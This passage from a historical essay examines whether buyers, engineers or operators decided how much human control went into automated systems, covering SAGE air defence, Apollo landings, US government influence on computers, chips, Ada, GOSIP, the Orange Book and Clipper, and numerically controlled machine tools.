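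Generals visited both laboratories and came away undecided, although Lincoln had guided real aircraft and Michigan had only simulated them. On 6 May 1953, General Earle Partridge, who commanded Air Force research, told Chidlaw that the Air Force would back Lincoln alone, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here."

Rozee concludes that MIT's connections and Killian's threat settled the matter. That fits the order of events, but Partridge did not explain his decision and may have had other reasons, including a new administration that wanted to pay for one system rather than two. Valley said he had won by shouting at Goode to sit down during a conference in England, but that anecdote is weak evidence. Whatever the reason, it is fairly clear that the future operators did not get what they preferred.

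### One interception

The winning system still left several decisions to people. An Air Force film shown at the 1998 lecture follows an attack from the first radar echo to the fighters' return. The film is useful evidence of who was supposed to decide what, but it is publicity. Edwards says that many SAGE tests were fudged and that the system probably would not have worked in a war.

Radars detected every aircraft in range and sent their readings to a direction centre. The computer combined the readings into tracks, which showed where each aircraft was and where it was going, and displayed them on screens. James Wong, who worked on SAGE's main control program, recalled that its designers built it around a 15-second radar sweep. Operators monitored the tracks at this stage but decided little. Technical limits adequately explain this division of work, since people plotting by hand could not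 keep up with fast bombers across a whole sector.

When a track had no known identity, the surveillance operators passed it to an identification section, whose staff used information held by the computer to decide whether it was hostile. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes a console at which an operator could ask about an object on the screen and use a light gun, a pointing device, to give an aircraft an identification number. Technology probably limited what the computer could decide here too, since a radar echo shows that something is in the sky but not whose it is. The 1951 MIT study that led to Lincoln Laboratory listed identification among radar's intrinsic weaknesses.

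An alarm then sounded in the weapons section. Two senior officers judged the threat from the tracks on their screens, and a weapons director received the hostile track and decided to send interceptor aircraft. That decision covered both the choice of weapon and the commitment to fight. There is no obvious technical reason for leaving it to an officer, since a computer that could work out an interception could also have started one against every track that the identification section marked as hostile. The arrangement more likely came from Air Force custom, because the posts in the room, from senior director down to intercept director, look very much like an ordinary chain of command. This is an inference from the arrangement, and the officers may also have had practical reasons, such as keeping fighters back for a second wave.

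The weapons director handed the fight to an intercept director, who supervised while the computer calculated the course and sent guidance signals directly to the fighters. After the fighters locked on to the bombers and fired rockets, the computer guided them home. Speed mattered more than custom at this step because the aircraft were closing faster than sound and a small error in the course would let a bomber through. Pilots gave up much of the freedom that the sceptical officers had wanted to protect.

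The weapons director was therefore in the loop, and the intercept director was closer to being on it.

### Who wrote the specifications

On paper, this division of work came from requirements, which SAGE's staff called operational specifications. People at Lincoln Laboratory drafted them. The laboratory's *Biweekly Report* (1955) of 7 October lists specifications for weapons assignment, intercept direction, height finding and the command post. The *Biweekly Report* (1955) of 21 October lists the same two names beside weapons assignment and intercept direction, and an IBM employee was working on specifications for both.

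Wong recalled that the specifications were also vague and incomplete, and that three programmers would interpret them in three ways. The programmers had to meet and agree on what the documents meant before anyone could write code. Some of the detail about what an operator could see or change may have come from those meetings.

The Air Force did take part in planning SAGE. MITRE, the non-profit company that later took over much of Lincoln's work on the system, records that the Air Defense Command and Lincoln jointly prepared the operational plan of March 1955. In McMullen's account, Lincoln first suggested three computers at separate sites in each sector. The Air Defense Command thought this too expensive and asked for all three at one site, where a commander could watch 800 tracks at once. Lincoln replied that the switching equipment would delay the programme by at least a year, and the two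 sides settled on pairs of computers.

Lincoln's answer settled the matter because nobody at the Air Defense Command could show that it was wrong. The command's staff suggested testing the first five centres properly before building the rest, but the schedule left no time. They also worried about missing components, but McMullen notes that these were a matter for "the developer, not the prospective user."

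Even the size of an officer's command depended on the computer. The Air Defense Command first planned 46 direction centres, because each computer could handle only a certain number of radars. When Lincoln found that the computer could handle more, the plan was cut to 32 centres, each covering a larger area. The finished network had just over twenty, close to the number Michigan had proposed. The operators thus got back some of the local control they had wanted from ADIS, though apparently not because anyone had given in to them.

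### Astronauts as operators

NASA was in practice the only American buyer of spacecraft that carried people into orbit, and the users were its own astronauts. *Digital Apollo* (2008), by the historian David Mindell, is the main account of how the astronauts argued for control. They were much more successful in this than the officers of the Air Defense Command.

Mercury, the first American spacecraft to carry people, ran all its important operations in an automatic sequence, as the engineer Jack Ganssle explains in a review of Mindell's book. Other pilots joked that the astronaut was "spam in a can". A National Space Society review describes a dispute between two design philosophies, one that treated the astronaut as a fairly passive passenger and one that treated the astronaut as an active pilot. Those who wanted an active pilot could point to the X-15 rocket plane, whose supporters credited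 its high success rate to its pilots.

Mercury's astronauts had manual controls, but mainly as a backup. Scott Carpenter needed them in 1962 when some of the automatic systems failed. He landed safely, about 250 miles off course. Some people thought he had proved that a pilot should be in the loop, and others loudly blamed him for flying badly. One flight couldn't settle the disagreement, because nobody knew how a different pilot, or a better automatic system, would have done.

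According to Ganssle, the astronauts rebelled against Mercury's design. The next spacecraft, Gemini, gave them more to do. During launch the crew still only managed the systems, but in orbit they were part of the control loop.

In each of the six Apollo Moon landings, the commander took control from the computer and landed with his hand on the stick, according to Penguin Random House's page for *Digital Apollo*. The computer still processed the stick's signals to work out which thrusters to fire, and it adjusted the engine to hold the rate of descent the commander had selected. The commander chose where to land while the computer made the fast, continuous corrections. On the return to Earth, the computer steered the capsule through the atmosphere. The crew watched its progress on a separate display and could fly by hand if the computer failed.

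The astronauts' success does not clearly support the view that engineers and operators decide, because the astronauts worked for the buyer, and a NASA contractor could fairly have said that the customer got what it wanted. SAGE and Apollo also had opposite outcomes, since the engineers prevailed over the future operators in SAGE, while the operators at NASA won a role that the first design had largely denied them. The astronauts had advantages over radar officers and machinists because there were few of them, the public knew their names, and they would be on board if the automatic system failed.

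### A veto and a first draft

Those who argue that the buyer holds the power reply that the buyer still paid and could refuse. The Navy nearly ended Whirlwind by cutting its budget, and the Air Force ended ADIS with a letter. In 1955 Air Force headquarters asked for a slower and cheaper SAGE schedule without consulting even the Air Defense Command.

The Air Force was only part of the buyer. After the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, the National Security Council approved automated data handling as part of a $20 billion air defence programme. On this reading, the government got the defence it wanted, and only some of its generals did not.

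But a buyer who can only refuse proposals has less power than the engineers who write them. Suppose designs range from 0, where people do everything by hand, to 10, where everything is automatic. The present system is at 0 and the buyer's ideal is 3. If the buyer can only accept or refuse a single offer, it will accept anything below 6, because that is closer to 3 than the present system is. Engineers who would like 9 will therefore offer something just under 6, and the buyer will accept nearly twice as much automation as it wanted.

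Political scientists call a proposer in this position an agenda setter. How much the agenda setter can get depends on what happens if the buyer says no:

| Buyer's alternative to the offer | How far that is from the buyer's ideal of 3 | Most automation the buyer will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 3 points | just under 6 |
| Keep it after a new threat has made it much worse | equivalent to 6 points | just under 9 |
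| Buy a rival design at 4 | 1 point | just under 4 |

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why the Soviet tests and Killian's complaint about competing programmes mattered so much to SAGE. The tests strengthened the engineers' position by making it harder for the Air Force to keep what it had. The complaint mattered because the Air Force's veto was strong only while it could choose ADIS instead. Once Michigan was out, the Air Defense Command could object to parts of Lincoln's plan but had no other system to buy.

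Suppliers who write the first draft don't have complete control either, because they try to guess what the customer will reject. Valley recalled that IBM's sales executives advised him to "give the customer a little of what he thinks he wants" so that he could stay in a position to provide what the customer really needed. If Lincoln's engineers left the launch decision to a weapons director because they expected generals to refuse anything else, the Air Force shaped that feature without drafting it.

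### Finding out who proposed what

Dated documents could distinguish those who designed a control feature from those who had a veto over it, if they show who first proposed the feature and what changed after the other side read the proposal. For SAGE's launch decision, a historian would start with the 1955 specification for weapons assignment and work backwards through Lincoln's earlier memos, the reports of Valley's committee and the Air Defense Command's letters.

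If the command insisted in a letter that an officer must commit the fighters, and the letter predates any Lincoln draft with that rule, the buyer originated the rule. If the rule first appeared in a Lincoln draft and the officers did not ask to change it in their comments, the engineers originated it and the buyer only accepted it. The clearest sign of a veto would be an early draft in which the computer launched fighters by itself, followed by complaints and a new version, though somebody would still have to check who had suggested the replacement.

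Some of the records survive. Edwards has pointed other historians to the report of Valley's committee, which expected more trouble from converting radar signals into digital form than from the computing. For Apollo, Mindell lists planning documents for the landing, including a 1966 paper by Donald Cheatham and Clarke Hackler on how the lander handled under a pilot's control. Technical papers like this usually describe a design after somebody has asked for it, so the astronauts' own memos and meeting notes would matter more. Other records are lost, including Wong's SAGE papers, which he kept for twenty years and then threw out when he cleared his attic.

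## The case that the buyer's influence is narrow or short-lived, from chips, software and encryption

An air defence network has no civilian customers, so the Air Force and its engineers could settle SAGE's design between themselves. But computers and chips soon had many other customers. People who think the buyer's influence is narrow or short-lived argue that suppliers stop putting the government's needs first once civilian demand exceeds government demand, and that later government requirements change little beyond the government's own equipment.

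American electronics is a good test of this view because the government went from being almost the only customer for some products to a minor one within about fifteen years. It tried to influence designs throughout, at first mostly through funding and purchases, and later more often through mandates.

### The first customer for computers

In the late 1940s, firms such as IBM and National Cash Register were reluctant to spend heavily on computers because nobody knew whether businesses would buy them, so the military paid instead. In *Military Roots*, a chapter of his book *Creating the Computer*, Flamm (1988) estimates that by 1950 the US government was funding computer research and development at $15 million to $20 million a year. About eighty organisations produced computers in the United States during the 1950s, and the military or a defence contractor funded or bought the first machine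 that most of them made. The first commercial computers were copies or adaptations of military ones.

Engineers carried designs from government projects into companies. Around 1948, when several military computers were running late, the Air Force paid the National Bureau of Standards to build a simple stopgap computer called SEAC. It cost about $188,000 and went into regular use in 1950. The bureau built it from standard, replaceable circuit modules, and the rest of the industry soon built computers this way too. Some of the bureau's engineers later left to develop a computer for Underwood, a business machine company.

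Government orders also made it less risky to start production. When IBM was considering full production of its 650 computer, it forecast sales of 250 machines, including 50 to the federal government. Mowery reports that the expected federal sales influenced IBM's decision to go ahead. IBM eventually sold 1,800, more than any other computer of the decade. By 1966 the federal government had no more than 10 percent of the computers installed in the country.

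Civilian customers had some influence on computer designs even at the start. Norberg (1993), in *New Engineering Companies and the Evolution of the United States Computer Industry*, compares two firms founded in 1946. The Navy helped set up Engineering Research Associates to keep its wartime codebreakers together, and the firm built machines for the Navy. The Eckert-Mauchly Computer Corporation had no such sponsor and had to look for customers. In 1947 it wrote a detailed proposal for the Prudential insurance company, explaining how its machine would handle premium billing, mortality studies and group insurance. Several public and private customers approved the design of the resulting UNIVAC computer. The proposals took time away from building it, but both firms had a computer to sell by 1951.

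The government's share held up longest where its needs were most unusual. In 1972 it still accounted for more than 40 percent of sales of the most powerful class of computers, which it used for work such as codebreaking and nuclear weapons design. By 1980 that share had fallen to about 13 percent.

### What the military bought when it bought chips

Private firms were sceptical about integrated circuits at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using the chips in its new System/360 computers. In the RAND Corporation paper *Anteing Up*, Slomovic (1988) credits two government decisions with moving them into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile.

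The usual figures for what followed come from a 1971 book by the economist John Tilton, and Slomovic reproduces them. In them, "government" means the Department of Defense, NASA and three other federal agencies.

| Year | Government share | Shipments to the government ($ million) | All integrated circuit shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
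| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

Tilton estimated the government's purchases for 1962 to 1964. Mowery gives a different series, in which the government's share was only 55 percent in 1965, so civilian customers may have become the majority in 1966 rather than 1967. The two series are close by the end of the decade, and Mowery's falls to 10 percent by 1978. The government lost its dominant position even though it bought more chips every year. Its purchases grew almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but the whole market grew almost eightyfold.

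None of the armed services got the design it had been paying for. The Army spent $26 million on its Micromodule programme between 1957 and 1963. The Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force on "molecular electronics", solid devices meant to do a circuit's job without reproducing its individual parts. The integrated circuit that Texas Instruments had invented at its own expense didn't fit any of these programmes, but the Air Force then gave the company a $1.15 million contract to develop it. The services wanted light, reliable electronics that used little power, and they bought an architecture that somebody else had chosen.

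There is better evidence that military requirements affected what chips are made of. Most early transistors used germanium, which fails at high temperatures. The military needed parts that worked across a wider temperature range, so it was a major source of demand for silicon. Production of silicon devices overtook that of germanium devices in 1966. But silicon was also better for integrated circuits, so it might have replaced germanium without military demand, though more slowly.

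The military also required its suppliers to arrange a "second source", another American company that could make an identical part, so that a missile programme wouldn't stop when one factory had trouble. To comply, companies had to exchange designs and teach each other how to make the parts. Mowery argues that this policy, together with antitrust settlements that made AT&T and IBM license their patents cheaply, helped new firms enter the industry and led to intense competition. He thinks these effects lasted long after the government's share of sales had collapsed, which counts against the view that its influence was brief.

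### Paying for chips after the market had moved on

By the 1970s, military chips often performed worse than commercial ones. The military wanted parts that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation and would stay on sale for as long as a weapon was in service, but chip makers had much larger customers without these requirements.

The Pentagon responded in 1980 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme (VHSIC), which paid companies to develop advanced chips for weapons. The Pentagon planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery says it failed to meet its objectives, and he takes this as a sign of how little influence the government had left in a commercial market.

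Slomovic, writing while the programme was still running, judged the engineering more favourably. All six companies in the main first phase delivered working systems, although most were late. But the chips were expensive, and managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk an untried technology. In 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. Intel had refused from the beginning to take part and was developing its own advanced chip.

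VHSIC technology may also have failed to spread because the Pentagon restricted its commercial use, fearing that the Soviet Union would copy it. The contractors had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell to the civilian market. The failure to spread therefore doesn't prove that civilian customers would have rejected the Pentagon's chips.

### Ada, the mandate that the Pentagon's own projects ignored

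The Pentagon once set a programming language for business as well as for itself. Around 1960 it backed the development of COBOL, which was designed for tasks such as payroll and accounts. It then required every general-purpose computer it bought to support COBOL, and every business program for defence use to be written in it. Mowery says this helped COBOL spread because the Pentagon bought such a large share of custom software.

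In the 1970s the Pentagon tried again, this time seeking one language for embedded systems, which are computers built into other equipment, such as a missile or a radar. According to a widely cited estimate, military software used at least 450 languages and dialects, and often only a system's original developer could maintain its software. The Pentagon consulted its contractors, allied governments and many of the world's programming language experts, and released Ada in 1980. In 1983 it required Ada for all new mission-critical software, and a 1987 directive extended the requirement to most of the software it bought or developed.

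By the 1990s Ada was widely used in defence but rare elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a study the Pentagon requested, cited an estimate that Ada accounted for 2 percent of computer applications in the United States. In the job advertisements the committee checked in two newspapers, Ada made up less than 3 percent of the references to programming languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23 percent.

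Ada had a poor start as a product. Good compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions a computer can run, took several years to appear. The early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive, and they were hard to get outside defence. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, chose another language and trained their staff in it. Ada's compilers later became as good as those for other languages, but by then these organisations saw no reason to reconsider it, so in Arthur's terms the government's design now had to overcome a competitor's lead.

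Commercial software widened that lead. The maker of a database or graphics package normally supplied an interface for programs written in C. The Ada version often came months or years later and cost more. A defence project that used Ada for an office system therefore had to do without the newest commercial tools or build its own interface to them.

The Pentagon didn't enforce its Ada mandate consistently either. Projects needed a waiver from a very senior official to use another language. The services granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and the committee's study, and refused few requests. Yet in 1994 C accounted for 22 percent of the mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages, although it had never been on the Pentagon's approved list, and Ada accounted for only 33 percent. Some of the non-Ada code was older than the mandate, but the committee concluded that many projects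 had ignored the rule. Some managers used Ada where it was a poor choice because they worried that asking for a waiver would make them look bad.

Ada therefore lacked a dominant buyer, a competitive product when it mattered, firm enforcement and acceptance by other customers. It is hard to say which did the most damage, though a comparison with COBOL helps a little. COBOL spread through business even though universities never liked it, so Ada's absence from most leading computer science departments probably wasn't decisive. The size of the Pentagon's share of the software market is a more plausible reason the two languages fared differently. The Pentagon's software spending grew more than thirtyfold between 1964 and 1990, after inflation, but its share of the industry's revenue was still declining by the early 1990s.

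The committee recommended keeping the Ada requirement for weapons and other warfighting software, where it judged the language better than the alternatives, and dropping the requirement elsewhere. It also wanted the Pentagon to either spend about $15 million a year supporting Ada or drop the requirement completely. The Pentagon was planning to cut that support to almost nothing. The committee admitted that its data on software quality were thin, and its members included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products.

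On 29 April 1997, Emmett Paige, the responsible assistant secretary of defense, ended the requirement to use Ada for all software, including weapons software, in a memo titled *Use of the Ada Programming Language*. Projects still had to consider Ada, but they could choose another language on grounds of cost, risk and compatibility. A clarification from Paige's staff, *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo* (Brown, 1997), confirmed that projects no longer needed waivers to use other languages. *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (Route Fifty, 1998) reported that the office in charge of the language would close that September.

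Ada survived, however. The Pentagon had about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon systems and no cheap way to translate them. Nextgov's *It's Ada vs. the commercial world* (1996) described Ada's dominance in weapons and aircraft electronics as unchallenged. Some civilian developers also adopted it for commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments, where a software fault can kill someone. The mandate failed to bring Ada into general use, but the language did well in the kind of work the Pentagon had designed it for.

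### The network rule that lost to the Pentagon's own network

In the 1980s, governments in several countries backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols for exchanging data between computers. International standards bodies had developed it so that customers could connect machines from different manufacturers. The US government adopted it through the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), published in 1988. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new network equipment.

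The rule governed what agencies bought but had much less effect on what they used. An agency could order equipment that supported OSI and then use it to run TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses. Many did, because TCP/IP already worked and the people they wanted to reach already had it. OSI products were late and often expensive. In 1995 the government revised the standard to let agencies choose other protocols.

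The government had enough purchasing power to get manufacturers to offer OSI, so its market share was probably not the main problem. OSI products were not competitive, and no one effectively checked whether agencies used them. OSI also lacked customers outside the government, and a network protocol has very little value without them.

TCP/IP was itself a government project. The Pentagon's research agency funded its development from the early 1970s and later paid the University of California at Berkeley to build it into a version of the Unix operating system that universities widely used. The Pentagon also required sites on the ARPANET, the agency's network of research computers, to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983 if they wanted to stay connected. By the time the government wanted agencies to replace TCP/IP under GOSIP, it had spent years building up TCP/IP's lead.

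The internet protocol the Pentagon chose spread to almost everyone and lasted, which counts against the idea that a government's influence ends with its market share. But later design decisions passed to engineers and companies over whom the Pentagon had little authority.

### The Orange Book and the classes that companies skipped

In 1983 the Pentagon published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger trace its history in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997). The military became concerned about computer security in the 1960s, when people with different security clearances began to share computers. Researchers responded with mathematical models of what a secure system should allow, and the Orange Book turned this work into a set of ranked security classes that the government could test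 products against.

The classes also divided decisions between people and the system. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. In the B classes and above, the system labels files and users by level of secrecy and enforces the labels, so an owner can't show a secret file to a colleague who lacks the right clearance. The top class, A1, uses the same controls but also requires mathematical proof about the design. The government used these classes as requirements in its contracts and the evaluations as acceptance tests.

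Companies mostly stopped at the C classes. Ordinary commercial operating systems reached C2, which mainly requires individual logins, file owners' control over who can use their files, and a record of who did what. Business customers wanted those features too. Only a handful of products reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation designed one for that class but cancelled it in 1990 before selling any, partly because it expected too few customers. An evaluation could also take years, by which time the manufacturer might have replaced the version under test.

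The Pentagon's purchases were enough to get a few highly secure products built, but not to make them common. The part of the Orange Book that spread let a file's owner decide whether to share it, while the part that took this decision away stayed largely in government, where people already worked under secrecy rules. MacKenzie and Pottinger's account ends with computer security splitting into separate approaches after the Orange Book appeared. An international scheme later replaced the Orange Book.

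### A telephone with a key for the police

The Clipper chip is the clearest example of a government trying to create a market through its own purchases. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decode the call. The design let callers choose whether to encrypt a call but left the decision to decode it to officials.

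The administration made the Clipper chip a voluntary federal standard in 1994. The government also ordered several thousand telephone encryption devices containing the chip, hoping that these early orders would lower the price and persuade other customers to follow. As a regulator, it could make stronger encryption of other kinds hard to export, which gave manufacturers another reason to use Clipper.

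Hardly anybody else bought the devices, and by 1996 the administration had moved on to other proposals for access to keys. Researchers had found technical weaknesses in the design, but a more basic problem was that customers paid for the device while the police benefited from the stored keys. Foreign customers had even less reason to want a telephone that the US government could decode. An order of several thousand was also tiny in a market where other firms could sell encryption without stored keys. A much larger order might have lowered the price, but a discount probably would not have won over customers who objected to the stored keys.

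### Early money and late mandates

These cases suggest that a government has more influence when it funds an option early than when it mandates one late. But this comparison combines a difference in method with a difference in timing, and separating the two changes the result.

| | Mainly funding or purchases | Mainly a requirement or standard |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large civilian market existed | computers, integrated circuits, TCP/IP | COBOL |
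| After civilian customers had other options | VHSIC, Clipper | Ada, GOSIP, Orange Book |

The designs in the top row spread widely, and those in the bottom row mostly didn't, apart from Ada, which found a niche, and the lower classes of the Orange Book. Timing therefore seems to matter more than whether the buyer used money or a mandate. COBOL spread under a mandate, while VHSIC didn't spread despite nearly $900 million in funding. The classification is rough, since TCP/IP had both a mandate and funding, and COBOL is the only example in its box.

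The designs in the top row may instead have spread because the government happened to want what other customers wanted, an explanation that fits almost as well. Businesses also wanted small, reliable electronics and networks that connected to each other, but few wanted radiation-resistant chips, proofs of security or encryption keys held for the police. Ada supports this explanation because the same mandate, at the same time, had different results in different fields. Civilian developers adopted the language in aviation and medicine, where they needed the same reliability as the Pentagon, and ignored it elsewhere. If this explanation is right, a human-control feature would spread when other customers valued it, and an early government order would help mainly by making it cheaper.

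The evidence for the top row is also weaker than it looks, because historians write more about early projects that succeeded. The Army's Micromodule, the Navy's thin-film circuits and the Air Force's molecular electronics all had early government funding, and none became the standard. If they count as separate attempts, early funding failed about as often as it worked. The successful cases also aren't fully independent, since they come from one country, mostly from one department, and from industries that bought from each other. Eight or nine such cases give fairly good grounds for expecting a late mandate to affect only the government's own equipment, but much weaker grounds for expecting any particular design to spread because the government paid for it early.

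## Whether numerical control took decisions from machinists, and whether the design lasted

Numerical control is one of the early cases, since the Air Force paid for it before it had a civilian market. Metalworking firms around the world later adopted it. That seems to support the view that the buyer decides, though the machines most firms eventually bought differed a good deal from the ones the Air Force ordered in 1955. Noble's argument was also about machinists, and a design can reach every factory while leaving many decisions with the person who runs the machine.

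### What operators did with the tapes

Noble's own 1979 essay, which examines how the machines were used in factories, provides some of the best evidence against a simple version of the argument. Managers had hoped to set pay rates from the running time of the tape, hire less skilled operators, and end pacing, the machinists' practice of holding down output, but Noble found that they got much less of this than they expected.

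Tape time was a poor guide because the tape ran the same way whatever the condition of the metal or the cutter. If a half-inch cutter wears down to 0.4995 inch, a slot it cuts in one pass comes out half a thousandth of an inch too narrow, even if the tape runs perfectly. Castings bend when an operator clamps them and spring back afterwards, which turns a flat cut into a curved one. One operator said that all the machines could do automatically was "produce scrap." Operators had to keep measuring, adjusting for wear and correcting the programmer's mistakes.

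Many employers put unskilled people on numerically controlled machines at first. But a wrong move could wreck very expensive equipment, and employers soon upgraded the job. Some paid their best machinists a premium to run the machines while keeping the official job grade low, apparently hoping the work would one day get easier. Unions fought over the grades and rates. A dispute in the winter of 1965 shut General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month.

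Machinists continued to pace their work because the machines had an override dial. The dial let them slow the feed when a cut was going badly, but they could also use it when the cut was going fine. In some shops Noble found every dial at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent, but an operator who kept the dial at 70 would still bring that down to 91. Others locked the dials and then had trouble getting usable parts, because operators could no longer slow the feed when a cut was going badly.

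Still, a machinist who can use a dial to slow down someone else's plan has less control than one who makes the plan. The sociologist Earl Lundgren, who surveyed larger shops in the late 1960s, saw planning move from the shop floor to the office on a large scale. Noble also cites a 1968 British study by Erik Christiansen, which found that only two kinds of automatic control, record-playback and the plugboard (which a machinist sets by hand), left machinists in charge of the whole machining process at their old pay. This evidence that the choice of design mattered is fairly direct but thin. Christiansen found only six record-playback machines, and the firms that bought them may have wanted to keep their machinists in charge anyway.

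### Similar machines in Lynn and Kongsberg

By the late 1970s, machines with their own small computers let operators change a program on the shop floor. Noble compared the Lynn plant with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many employees, made similar aircraft parts and turbines, and used the same types of machine.

At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the evening or night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, operators edited programs routinely. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed some, and occasionally rearranged the whole program. When they finished a batch, they pressed a button to make a corrected tape, which a programmer checked and filed for next time. One programmer said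 he didn't mind, because the operator knew best how to get the most from the machine.

Much of the difference is due to the Norwegian metalworkers' union, which hired the government's computing centre in 1971 to study the new systems and later negotiated agreements that gave it a say in new technology. Kongsberg also had a shop steward whose job was to examine each new computer system before it arrived. Kongsberg was an arms maker, so military customers evidently didn't require managers to keep operators out of the programs.

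Managers sometimes kept programming from operators who could have learned it. Two managers in Connecticut first told Noble that programming was beyond their operators, then agreed that operators already read the tapes to catch mistakes. They finally admitted that they did not want operators to write programs.

Clegg, Kemp and Wall (1984), in *New technology*, similarly concluded from two case studies that a firm that buys computer-controlled machines can still choose who controls them from day to day. Neither they nor Noble could say how often firms chose the operators. In broader research, Maryellen Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, found that white-collar and blue-collar workers in American plants shared control of programmable machines, which fits neither the managers' hopes nor the idea that machinists had won back control.

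In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), Kelley examined why some plants let machinists program and others did not. She used a national survey of production managers from 1986 and 1987, based on a random sample of plants in 21 industries, stratified by size. The kind of machine and the market for the product did not alone determine whether machinists programmed. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to give blue-collar workers the most opportunity to program, even after Kelley allowed for technology and economic conditions. The answers came from managers, so they probably understate informal practices such as turning down the dial.

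Studies differ on whether numerical control reduced the skill needed to run machine tools. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, cite a 1991 study in which machine shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, and a 2007 study in which plants with computer-controlled machines demanded more skill from newly hired operators. Both findings could be right, because a shop can employ fewer machinists and expect more from the operators it hires.

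### An argument about who owned the machines

When Noble's book appeared in 1984, the journalist James Fallows reviewed it in The New York Review of Books. He admired the history but was much less persuaded by what he saw as its implication, that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. But Noble's earlier essay had reported that the deskilling mostly didn't happen as planned.

B. Kuttner, who ran a computer company serving the tool and die trade, objected on different grounds in a letter to the magazine that December, arguing that Noble had studied the wrong users. He said about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops and fewer than 10 percent in aerospace. Job shops liked the machines for batches of 50 to 2,000 fairly simple parts, such as a plate with dozens of holes. Larger batches justified a special machine, and smaller ones were still worth making by hand.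 Kuttner said he had never seen a shop adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in control of it, though he conceded that aerospace plants had separated programming from cutting.

Fallows replied with a trade magazine's 1983 inventory, in which plants with more than 100 employees held 60 percent of numerically controlled equipment. Kuttner had defined job shops as firms with fewer than fifty people, so his 90 percent can't be right if the inventory is roughly accurate. Kuttner had written his letter on holiday, without his references. But the inventory doesn't show whether his figure for aerospace is right, because large plants also made cars, engines and farm machinery.

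The same large plants held 60 percent of all machine tools, so by 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in them than ordinary machinery was, and the smallest plants' share was still growing. These figures, which Fallows reported, cast doubt on his view that the concentration was the predictable result of years of Air Force subsidy. The Air Force's design may have shut small shops out in 1960, as Noble argued, but it was no longer doing so 25 years later.

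### The cheaper machine

Small shops adopted numerical control because programs became easier to change at the machine. Early control units had fixed circuits that could only carry out the instructions on the tape, so correcting one feed rate required a new tape from the office. In the mid-1970s manufacturers replaced those circuits with a microprocessor, a small computer on a chip, and began to call the result computer numerical control. The control could now hold the program in memory, so an operator could change a line and run it again, or enter the positions of forty holes directly from the blueprint. F. P. Caruthers had tried to sell a similar system, with punched keys and dials, in the 1950s.

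Japanese toolmakers had begun to simplify the machine even earlier. As Boustan and colleagues explain, American machines used closed-loop control, in which sensors measure the tool's position. Japanese makers chose open-loop control, which sends pulses to the motor without checking that it moved. If each pulse moves the table 0.0005 inch and the motor misses two of them, the cut is off by 0.001 inch and the control cannot detect the error. Open-loop control was not good enough for aircraft at first, but it suited many other industries and cost far less.

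In the RAND study *Adaptation to Change in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*, Alexander (1990) considers these smaller, simpler machines for small shops the key to Japan's success. Japanese computer-controlled lathes averaged about 5 tons in the 1970s, while West German ones averaged over 13. Japan's share of the lathe market outside Japan rose from 5.6 percent in 1975 to 35.7 percent within five years. By 1986 Japanese firms supplied two-thirds of the lathes American industry bought.

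The five largest Japanese makers of these lathes lost money from 1975 to 1978 while they built capacity and set prices for sales volumes they had not yet reached. Liebowitz and Margolis had described this way of escaping lock-in, and it worked even though the leading design had started with an enormous government subsidy.

Japan's government may also have helped develop the cheaper designs. Boustan and colleagues say that its trade ministry supported these designs and gave toolmakers incentives to develop them. Alexander relies on research by David Friedman, who found that the ministry's plans for the industry failed and that demand from small domestic firms drove development instead. Government loans covered about 11.5 percent of the industry's investment from 1956 to 1965 and almost none for many years afterward. On either account, the ministry influenced the design without being the main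 customer.

### Whether the Air Force led American toolmakers astray

According to *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* (Finegold, Brendley and colleagues, 1994), a study that Congress requested, the United States was the world's largest producer of machine tools at the start of the 1980s, but by the end of the decade it made less than half as much as Japanese and German firms.

*Learning and path-dependence in the diffusion of innovations* (Mazzoleni, 1997) uses numerically controlled tools as a case of path dependence. One possible explanation of this kind is that the Air Force led American firms to build the wrong machine. American toolmakers would have learned from aircraft companies that wanted precision and could pass on the cost, while Japanese toolmakers learned from small shops that could not. Both would then have kept improving what they already knew how to make.

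Alexander is more cautious. He lists the dominance of large users among about a dozen explanations that people in the industry had offered, and says all of them need testing. Other causes certainly contributed, including a recession, an overvalued dollar and a long decline in American demand for machine tools. More than 40 American firms made milling machines, and one of them could presumably have built a cheap one. Alexander calls their failure to respond a puzzle.

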